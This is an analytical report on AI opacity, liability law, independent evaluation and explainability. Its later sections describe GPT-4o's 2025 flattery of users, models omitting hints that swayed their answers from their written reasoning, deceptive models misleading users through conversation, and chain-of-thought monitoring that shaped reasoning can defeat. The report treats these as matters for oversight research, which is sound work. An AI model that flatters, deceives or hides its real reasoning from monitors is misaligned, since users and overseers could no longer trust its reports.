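An examiner should check whether anyone knew about a problem before accepting that nobody could have known. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a program that the US insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. The company called it a "care-support tool", but the news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the program's predictions. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the program went live.

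For years UnitedHealth resisted disclosing how the program worked. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. People can understand a 1 per cent target without interpreting a neural network, and the target may explain better than the network's weights why patients lost their care.

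According to the lawsuit, fewer than one in 500 of the patients who were denied care appealed, and about nine in ten of those appeals succeeded. Cofone concludes that the system was making many errors and that almost none were corrected. As with the other insurance appeals, the success rate among the few who appealed doesn't show how many of the remaining denials were wrong. But the company had both figures, and together they gave it good reason to review a sample of the denials.

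Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system if they knew how it worked, and that the details are trade secrets. Cofone replies that gaming is a problem only if people can change the facts that count, can do so easily, and don't improve their actual standing in the process. Someone who pays her bills on time for years to get a better credit score, for example, has become a better credit risk. All three conditions sometimes hold, as they might if GOV-1 published its preference for exchange programmes. On trade secrets, Cofone asks what a particular disclosure would give away, since some disclosures, such as a program's error rates, do not reveal its code.

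One lawsuit can't show that secrecy is usually a choice, and Cofone accepts that engineers often can't say why a complex model produced a particular output. But they can still describe the data that went in, how they tested the model and how often it was wrong, and if the developer never measured these things, that was also a choice.

### Liability without an explanation

A court can also make someone pay for harm without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. Fernández Llorca and colleagues distinguish three kinds of liability, which differ in what a victim, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery drone, must prove.

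- Under *fault-based liability*, she must prove that someone was careless, for example by skipping maintenance, and that this caused her injury.
- Under *strict liability*, whoever uses a dangerous thing for their own purposes bears the loss if the danger materialises. She only has to prove that the drone hit her.
- Under *product liability*, she must prove that the drone was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless.

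Opacity causes the fewest problems under strict liability, because the reasons for the drone's behaviour don't matter. Strict liability works less well when it is unclear whether the machine contributed to the harm. A tumour injures a patient whether or not a program looks at her scan, so she would still have to show that the program made a difference.

Opacity is a serious obstacle in product liability. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They found that, even assuming the defendant hands over its documentation, training data and logs, an expert could have great difficulty proving a defect or its connection with the injury. They called for rules that ease the burden on victims.

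The EU has since adopted such rules in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to bring their national laws into line. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. The new one expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developers as manufacturers.

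The starting point remains that the victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But under Article 9, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Article 10 then requires courts to presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
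- They presume the causal link if she has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it.
- They presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and she shows that what she needs to prove is likely.

The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. It also mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to explain which features of the AI make it difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

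### One claim with and without the presumption

The scan reader missed 3 in 100 tumours overall but 12 in 100 among patients who had had chest surgery. Suppose its developer puts it on the market in 2027 and a hospital uses it to clear a woman who has had chest surgery. Nine months later a radiologist finds a tumour, looks at the first scan again and says the tumour was already visible. The woman needs a much bigger operation than she would have needed earlier, and she sues the developer.

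Without the new rules, she could prove her injury with her medical records but would struggle to prove anything else. One missed tumour doesn't establish a defect, since every program and every radiologist misses some. She would need to know how the program performs on people like her, and only the developer has the test results. In 2017, under the old directive, the Court of Justice allowed national judges to rely on circumstantial evidence in a case about a vaccine. But a claimant who can't see any of the other cases has little circumstantial evidence to offer.

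Under the new rules, the claim could go as follows.

1. She shows the court both scans and the radiologist's opinion, which make her claim plausible, and asks for the developer's test results.
2. The developer hands over results for 1,000 tumours. Nobody had ever sorted them by medical history. Her expert does, and finds that the program missed 12 of the 100 tumours in patients with earlier chest surgery. If the true rate in that group were 3 in 100, a result this bad would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.
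3. The expert compares the program with one that really did miss only 3 in 100 in this group. That program could have missed at most 3 of the same 12 tumours, so it would have found at least 9. On these figures, there is at least a 75 per cent chance that it would have found hers.
4. She argues that to prove more she would have to explain why the network overlooked her particular tumour, which nobody can do. If the court agrees that this is excessively difficult, and that a defect and a causal link are likely, it must presume both.
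5. The developer tries to rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that she would have needed the same operation nine months earlier.

| What she must establish | Without the presumption | With the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Full proof | Full proof |
| Defect | Full proof that the program was less safe than people may expect | A likely defect |
| Causal link | Full proof that a sound program would have spared her the injury | A likely link |

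The presumption helps more in some countries than in others. An Irish civil court asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so a 75 per cent probability might be enough without the presumption. A German court normally has to be much more certain, so the presumption could decide the case there.

If the developer had refused to hand over the results, the court would have presumed a defect anyway. Withholding records therefore hurts a company's case, even when those records would have cleared it.

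The developer has better arguments about what counts as a defect. Across all patients, the program misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, and a court might hesitate to call it defective for being worse in one group. A warning that nobody had checked its performance after chest surgery would strengthen the developer's case, because courts must consider the information that comes with a product. The developer could also claim that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, a defence that the directive generally allows. That defence should fail, because the evidence was in the developer's own test results and anyone could have found it by sorting them.

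Nobody in this case learns why the network missed the tumour. That helps the woman, but it means the developer could pay her and leave the program unchanged.

The directive also leaves out most of the people in this report. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. People cannot claim under it for financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone. CK could not use it to sue over a phone contract, nor could someone rejected by Ted's screener. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove fault in a wider range of cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

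### The examiner as a third audience

Courts usually become involved after someone has been hurt. An examiner can investigate earlier and use technical evidence that a patient couldn't interpret, but she may see only what the developer agrees to show her. The evaluation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, shows that an examiner can learn a lot even with this limit, though the public may be able to check little of it.

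METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to people outside the company because faster progress leaves less time to check one model before the next arrives. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators to the work for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

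The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Using the company's own index of test scores, they estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

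Readers can't fully find out why METR settled on a figure near two. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Under the agreement, the company could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, which is better than if the report had left it out without telling them. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert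 who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

The evaluators' access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August 2026 the company's public report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below double and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers little indication of how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning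 threshold.

Members of the British Parliament then asked to see the rest. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

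Byrne's argument is stronger. The risk that competitors will learn something is a good reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that promises confidentiality. In CK's case, a company that claimed a trade secret had to show the disputed material to an authority or a court. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

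### Auditors under the White House Accord

More developers will soon have outside examiners. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December:

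- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments make clear who must answer, but they are vague about the other parts of accountability. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the commitments are voluntary, it is also unclear what would happen to a company whose auditor found something alarming.

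An outside auditor with good access could find things that a company would prefer to ignore. But the companies will be hiring their own auditors, and that arrangement can go wrong, as it has in financial auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. The US Congress responded by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating a public body to inspect the auditors.

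### Trusting examiners or publishing the evidence

If most people can't judge a model for themselves, they might rely on institutions that can. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) develops this idea in a three-stage proposal called LoBOX.

1. Reduce accidental opacity, which comes from avoidable causes such as missing documentation, confusing design and institutional secrecy.
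2. Put bounds on the opacity that remains because the model is too complex even for experts to follow. A hospital might forbid a scan reader to act alone, document each diagnosis and let patients consult a human expert.
3. Delegate trust to institutions, through audits, ethics boards and certification, so that people can rely on sound procedures when they cannot understand the system.

Herrera and Calderón compare this with vaccines, which people accept without understanding the biochemistry. The comparison is useful, but delegated trust needs checks. Researchers publish the results of vaccine trials, other scientists can criticise them, and regulators can keep a vaccine off the market. People who trust METR's conclusion about Anthropic have much weaker checks to rely on, because outsiders can't examine most of the key evidence and METR has no power to stop anything.

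One objection to delegated trust is capture, in which an examiner comes to serve the organisation it examines. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. METR's record so far counts against this worry. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) still fell under old terms that let the company veto publication, though the company made no redactions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR evaluators have had access comparable to an employee's since October, and the company can't veto their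 conclusions.

Dependence on the developer's cooperation is a harder problem, because Anthropic granted all of this and could presumably stop. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Someone who only pretends to cooperate can also fool an examiner who depends on cooperation. The Ombudsman who cleared Robodebt was a public official with legal powers, yet a misleading account from the department still defeated the investigation.

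Publishing the evidence would reduce this dependence, because anyone could look for mistakes. The usual objections are that publication would enable gaming and weaken security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators should therefore see it on the public's behalf. This argument is convincing for details of how to get around a model's safeguards. Publishing the exact contents of a safety test could also spoil the test, since later models might learn from it. Herrera and Calderón add that full transparency can overwhelm people who aren't experts or make an unfair system look fair.

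These objections are weak when applied to publishing results. An insurer could publish how many people it refused, how many appealed and how many won their appeals, and this would not help anyone cheat. Those figures would let patients and journalists see that something might be wrong. Cofone proposes disclosing aggregate results to the public, detailed validation studies to regulators and code to auditors bound by confidentiality.

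The division is harder to apply to METR's assessment, where the results depend on evidence that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish. Some assessments need less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the evaluators stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions. But that report dealt with the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies, while a study of how fast a company is improving its models contains information that its competitors especially want. A second team of experts could read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether they agreed with METR. This would keep trade secrets private while giving the public more than one evaluator's judgement to rely on.

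## Whether solving one problem helps with the other

If a second team of experts checked METR's redacted evidence, they would learn a lot about Anthropic's research, but the public would learn only whether they agreed with METR. Knowledge about an AI system often stays with the people who acquired it. This matters for deciding what to fund. If developers' understanding reliably spread to the people their systems affect, a government could pay for interpretability research and expect clearer refusal letters to follow. Four claims about how the two kinds of understanding are related need separate tests:

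- Affected people can't understand a system unless its developers do.
- If developers understand a system, affected people will come to understand it too.
- When affected people understand a system, they help its developers.
- Helping one group to understand a system can make it harder for the other.

### Whether developers must understand a system first

The case for the first claim is that nobody can explain a decision to the people it affects without knowing the reason for it. If Ted doesn't know that his résumé screener marks people down for attending certain colleges, neither he nor the employer can tell a rejected applicant about it.

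*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports that end users tend not to ask for detailed technical explanations, because they don't expect to understand them. They would rather know that a model is in use, what data it uses and whether a third party has audited it. A hospital could tell them all of this without anyone having interpreted the network.

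Even someone who does want a reason can often get a counterfactual, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A lender can work this out by rerunning a network with different inputs, even if the network's developer can't interpret it. A customer who disputes a phone bill doesn't read the billing program, and *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), which surveyed people who had tried explanation tools, observes that for end users the internal mechanisms are "opaque either way", with or without AI.

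The claim is more convincing for risks nobody has thought to measure. If the developer had known that the scan reader relied on the shape of the ribs, someone might have tested it on patients who had undergone chest surgery. Affected people therefore depend on developers' understanding mainly for warnings about problems no one has noticed yet, and much less for answers about decisions already made.

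### Whether developers' understanding is enough

Robodebt is a counterexample to the second claim, since the department understood income averaging and the people who received its letters did not. The evidence about honest developers also gives the claim little support, which weakens a possible reply that officials were hiding the method and that honest developers who understood a system would explain it.

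*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Some of the organisations without explanation tools wanted them for answering customers' complaints. But those that had deployed such tools mostly gave the explanations to their own engineers, who used them to check models before release. Engineers received the explanations in five of the paper's eight examples, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. Only one example used counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed for people like refused loan applicants. It concerned access to Medicare, and the explanations went to engineers.

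Organisations had several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. The explanations often conflicted with the judgement of experts such as loan officers, partly because models had learned patterns with no causal basis. Such a conflict can help an engineer find a fault but would only give a customer a strange reason. Realistic counterfactuals were also hard to compute quickly, and some explanations risked exposing private data. Many organisations had never decided what purpose their explanations should serve.

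That was before chatbots became common, and developers' aims seem to have changed since. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language software, ten of them from industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. The specialists' most common motive for using explanation methods was to justify a model's outputs, often to win users' trust. However, 11 of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. For example, an explanation could make sense to a specialist but confuse a client. The interviewees in the two studies were different kinds of people, so comparing the results can't establish a trend, and neither study measured whether customers understood what they were told.

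Nahar and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They asked 194 graduate students, most with some experience in data science or software engineering, to explain an imaginary device that screens people with diabetes for a potentially blinding eye disease. They had a trained network, a set of eye images and some teaching on explanation tools, and the task was meant to take about eight hours. The students wrote general documentation, such as a handbook for nurses, and an explanation of one person's result, such as a handout for a patient.

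The researchers judged that 88 per cent of the solutions would probably make no sense to someone without machine learning expertise. Almost half of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of an eye image without describing what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Some of the students had instructions to use language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, but only four of the explanations of individual results met that standard.

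In a second experiment, the researchers graded students on whether they followed the written policy. More of them included the required items, and more described how the device fitted into a patient's care, but the explanations were hardly any easier to understand. Similarly, developers could comply with a law that requires them to explain their systems without making patients any better informed.

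One of the better handouts told the patient what disease the scan showed, that it could lead to blindness, and that they should see an eye specialist urgently. The clinicians the researchers consulted preferred an even shorter handout, with the result, the personal data used, the next step and someone to contact with questions, but without the highlighted image.

This experiment is a limited test of the second claim. The researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of giving them to patients, and the students had no medical staff to consult. The students also didn't fully understand the network, so the experiment can't show what perfect understanding would achieve. But their most common mistakes were using technical language and forgetting what the reader needed to do next. A better account of the network's inner workings would not have corrected either mistake, and it might have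 given the students more technical detail to put in the handout.

Tools aimed at developers don't always give them much understanding to pass on to the people the AI affects. Participants in *Explainability for Embedding AI* had trouble finding faults that the researchers had added to fairly simple examples. The paper also suggests that experienced users may mainly look for confirmation of what they already suspect.

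### A model that teaches its user

A language model might be able to do the translation that the students found so hard. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models should actively help people understand them through conversation. They call this agentic interpretability, and it has three parts:

- The model offers help without waiting for the right question.
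- The conversation continues over several turns, so that the user can ask about whatever is still unclear.
- The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user builds up a picture of how the model behaves.

Researchers had already extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. In one example, Kim and colleagues imagine a version that can talk, notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and sets puzzles to match. A lender's model could similarly adapt its explanations to a refused applicant. If she said she planned to take a better-paid job in another city, it could warn her that moving would lower her score, which a standard letter would not do.

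A conversation can fit an explanation to one person's needs, which no developer could do in advance for every user. But the explanation may be incomplete, because the conversation covers only what the user asks about and what the model brings up, and this may leave out important behaviour. Kim and colleagues contrast this approach with "inspective" methods, such as mechanistic interpretability, which examine the model's internals and aim to be exhaustive and precise.

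They keep the two approaches apart because agentic interpretability relies on the model's cooperation. A model trying to mislead people could do so through the conversation, so they suggest that inspective methods may be better for detecting deception or hidden goals. Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its own behavior. They compare it to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach grammar.

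They suggest one way to combine the approaches, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would change parts of a model's internal activity while asking it to explain the effects, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see happening inside it. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. A model may also make false confessions when researchers alter its activity, as the honesty steering in AuditBench showed.

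Another worry is that information about a user's beliefs can help a model persuade her as well as teach her. If she judges the lesson by how helpful it feels, a manipulative style could sway her, much as it could sway the lay judges of AI debates. Kim and colleagues propose a better measure, whether she can predict what the model will do in new cases. After the conversation, a lender could show the applicant five altered applications and ask which ones the model would accept. If each answer were equally likely, someone guessing would get all five right only about 3 per cent of the time.

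This would catch most explanations that are pleasant but wrong, but it would miss an aim that affected one application in 1,000, because a user who didn't know about the aim could still predict ordinary decisions almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues are therefore right not to offer their method as a replacement for an alignment audit.

### How users noticed GPT-4o's flattery

The third claim is that users can also help developers understand a model. A developer can test only some of the ways people will use a model, while its users see it in every situation that arises. In April 2025, users noticed a fault that the developer's own checks had missed.

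OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks measured flattery. The company decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts.

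OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained that it was too agreeable. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

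User feedback had also helped cause the problem. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, and people often like answers that agree with them. Complaints that the model now praises everything are more useful because they describe a pattern, and a developer will lose that information if it treats both kinds of feedback as "what users want".

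The episode supports only a modest version of the third claim. Users noticed what the model did without needing to understand why, and OpenAI had to work out the cause. Users also weren't the only people who could have raised the alarm, because the expert testers had already sensed a problem. The complaints may have mattered as much for the pressure they put on OpenAI as for the information they contained. The company has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, test for flattery, and sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.

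Some complaints are more useful to engineers when the people making them understand the decision. An applicant who knows only that the lender refused her can report that the decision seems unfair. If the lender tells her that it counted €8,000 of debt, she can report that she owes €2,000, and the engineers have a specific record to trace. Orgad and colleagues also suggest that a clinician who finds a model's explanations unreliable may reveal a failure that its engineers had missed.

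### What complaints and appeals can reveal

The main advantage of complaints is the number of situations they cover. A fault too rare to show up in a developer's tests can still appear hundreds of times a day once the public uses the model. If it appears 500 times a day and one in 50 of the people affected reports it, the developer will receive ten reports daily. The developer still has to notice that these ten describe the same fault, and they may be scattered among thousands of other complaints.

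This works only if people recognise that something is wrong. GPT-4o's flattery was conspicuous, and a milder version might have pleased people without arousing suspicion. A patient doesn't know that software missed a tumour on their scan, and a customer whose assistant slightly favours one supplier sees nothing to complain about. Complaints also can't alert a developer to something a model has not done yet.

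Appeals have an advantage over complaints because a reviewer decides whether the person was right, so each successful appeal gives the developer an example of a probable mistake. But some groups appeal more often than others. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 homeowners and 1,000 tenants, and 20 per cent of the homeowners appeal but only 2 per cent of the tenants do. If every appeal succeeds, the developer sees 200 mistakes about homeowners and 20 about tenants. The developer might conclude that the model has a problem with homeowners and retrain it on their cases, leaving most of the mistakes about tenants in place. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would show that both groups had the same problem.

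A complaint also has to reach someone who can use it. An applicant will usually complain to the bank, which may correct her case without telling the company that built the model. The same mistake can then happen at every other bank that bought the system. Contracts between developers and deployers could require deployers to pass on confirmed mistakes, but reporting a mistake does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. In the Robodebt case, tribunals repeatedly told the department about the fault, and it carried on.

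### Hiding a model's reasoning from its users

The two aims can compete for time. One student in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues complained that engineers should be working on systems instead of writing documentation. A larger budget would solve that problem. A more serious conflict arises when developers and users both want to read the same text, and making it suitable for users could spoil it for developers.

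Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to do so an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it decided to show users only a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI explains this decision in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

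1. If the reasoning is faithful and readable, developers can use it to monitor the model, for example to see whether it is manipulating the user.
2. This works only if the model can reason freely, so the company must not train the reasoning to follow its policies or to suit users' preferences.
3. Reasoning that nobody has trained in this way may contain material that the company doesn't want to show to users.
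4. The company should therefore keep the raw reasoning to itself.

OpenAI also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and accepted that the decision had disadvantages.

Training a model's reasoning to look acceptable can make it less informative about what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore suggests that a company that wants to show users acceptable reasoning could give them a version summarised or cleaned up by a separate model and leave the original unchanged.

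The argument is weaker at the third and fourth steps. A company can show people a text without training the model on their reactions to it, so OpenAI could have published the raw reasoning and tolerated some embarrassing passages. The best reply is that OpenAI would then have faced constant commercial pressure to clean them up. That fear is reasonable, but it is about the company's self-control, and hiding the reasoning makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its promise.

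In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the day o1 was released, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected that customers were paying for reasoning they couldn't see. He wrote that, for someone who builds products on these models, hiding key details of how a prompt was evaluated "feels like a big step backwards". He took "competitive advantage", one of OpenAI's reasons for hiding the reasoning, to mean stopping other companies from training their own models on it. If so, this part of OpenAI's case concerns an ordinary trade secret, which an examiner could see in confidence, and is unrelated to any conflict between developers' and users' understanding.

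Other companies have since done much the same. Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries, and VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that users of its developer forum called the change a "massive regression". Anthropic began summarising with its Claude 4 models, giving "preventing misuse" as a reason. At first, only about 5 per cent of thought processes were long enough to need a summary, according to the models' system card, quoted by a commenter in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. But Anthropic's current documentation states that what customers see is "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models omit even the summary unless a customer asks for it. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, notes that models whose weights are public still reveal their reasoning,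 which can be long and confusing.

Most laypeople probably lose little when they get a summary instead of pages of muddled raw reasoning, provided that the summary is accurate. Businesses that build products on these models lose more. One of Google's customers complained that they couldn't diagnose problems without the raw reasoning. Such a business may also have to explain a decision to the person it affects. If a bank's assistant wrongly refuses someone a refund, the bank can repeat the conversation with one fact changed, but it can't look up what the model wrote before it refused.

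Users also have trouble checking whether a summary of an AI's reasoning is accurate. If an agent checking twelve contracts couldn't open one and mentioned this only in its reasoning, a summary could easily leave it out. Developers could let an independent examiner compare a random sample of summaries with the original reasoning and publish how often something important was missing. This would give users some evidence about the summaries without putting pressure on the reasoning.

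The conflict therefore arises only when a developer shapes its own evidence to suit an audience. Correcting the debt recorded in an applicant's file, for example, does not involve this.

### One test for two audiences

Courts and research teams have arrived at similar ways of judging explanations. In CK's case, the Court of Justice accepted that it could be enough to tell her how a change in her data would have changed the result. CHIVE evaluates an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how changing the prompt will change a model's behaviour. In both cases, a good explanation identifies what would change the outcome, and anyone who can run the model can test the explanation by making that change.

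The two audiences use the test differently, however.

| | A refused applicant or a court | A research team |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A fact about one person | A prompt, the training data or the model's internal activity |
| Which cases matter | The decision in dispute | Many cases, including ones that have not happened yet |
| What counts as success | The stated change would have reversed the decision | The explanation correctly predicts the effects of new changes |
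| What an omission means | Often harmless, if the stated change is true and useful | Possibly the very thing the team is looking for |

An experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic shows why omissions are difficult to judge. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. If an explanation should include whatever would change the outcome, this reasoning left out something important.

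Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this kind of test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any short account of a large computation leaves something out. By other measures, much of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful, including more than half of it for some models.

How much an omission from an explanation matters depends on who is reading it. A research team looking for hidden influences can't accept an explanation that leaves out a hint that changed the answer, even if the rest is true. A refused applicant can often manage with one true statement about her income, but an omission can harm her too if the missing factor is her race or a mistake in her file.

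Orgad and colleagues add that an explanation can accurately reflect a model's behaviour and still be unusable, so faithfulness and ease of understanding need separate tests.

Even so, checks made for one audience can produce evidence for the other. Suppose a lender's model decides almost every application by income, debt and years at an address, but refuses anyone who banks with a particular rival. Nobody intended or knows about this rule. The model refuses 4,000 of 10,000 applicants, including all ten who use the rival bank. The lender writes its refusal letters using a simple formula that closely matches the model's decisions, and each letter tells the applicant how much more income would have been enough for approval.

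The statement is true in 3,990 of the letters. If the lender reruns the model with the higher income, the model accepts those applicants but still refuses the other ten. A check meant to protect applicants from false letters has therefore also given the engineers ten cases to investigate, and they may notice that all ten applicants use the same bank. The lender would have to check every letter, because a random sample of 100 would have only about a 22 per cent chance of including any of the ten. If nobody who used the rival bank had applied yet, checking the letters would not expose the problem, and the engineers would need an audit that tested changes no applicant had prompted.

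Once the engineers have confirmed the cause, the lender can tell the ten applicants that the higher income would have been enough only if they had also banked elsewhere. That explanation is short and true, and it correctly predicts what the model will do in new cases, so it would meet both the applicants' test and the research team's. A court would still have to decide whether a lender may refuse people for using a competitor, because experiments on the model can't settle that question.
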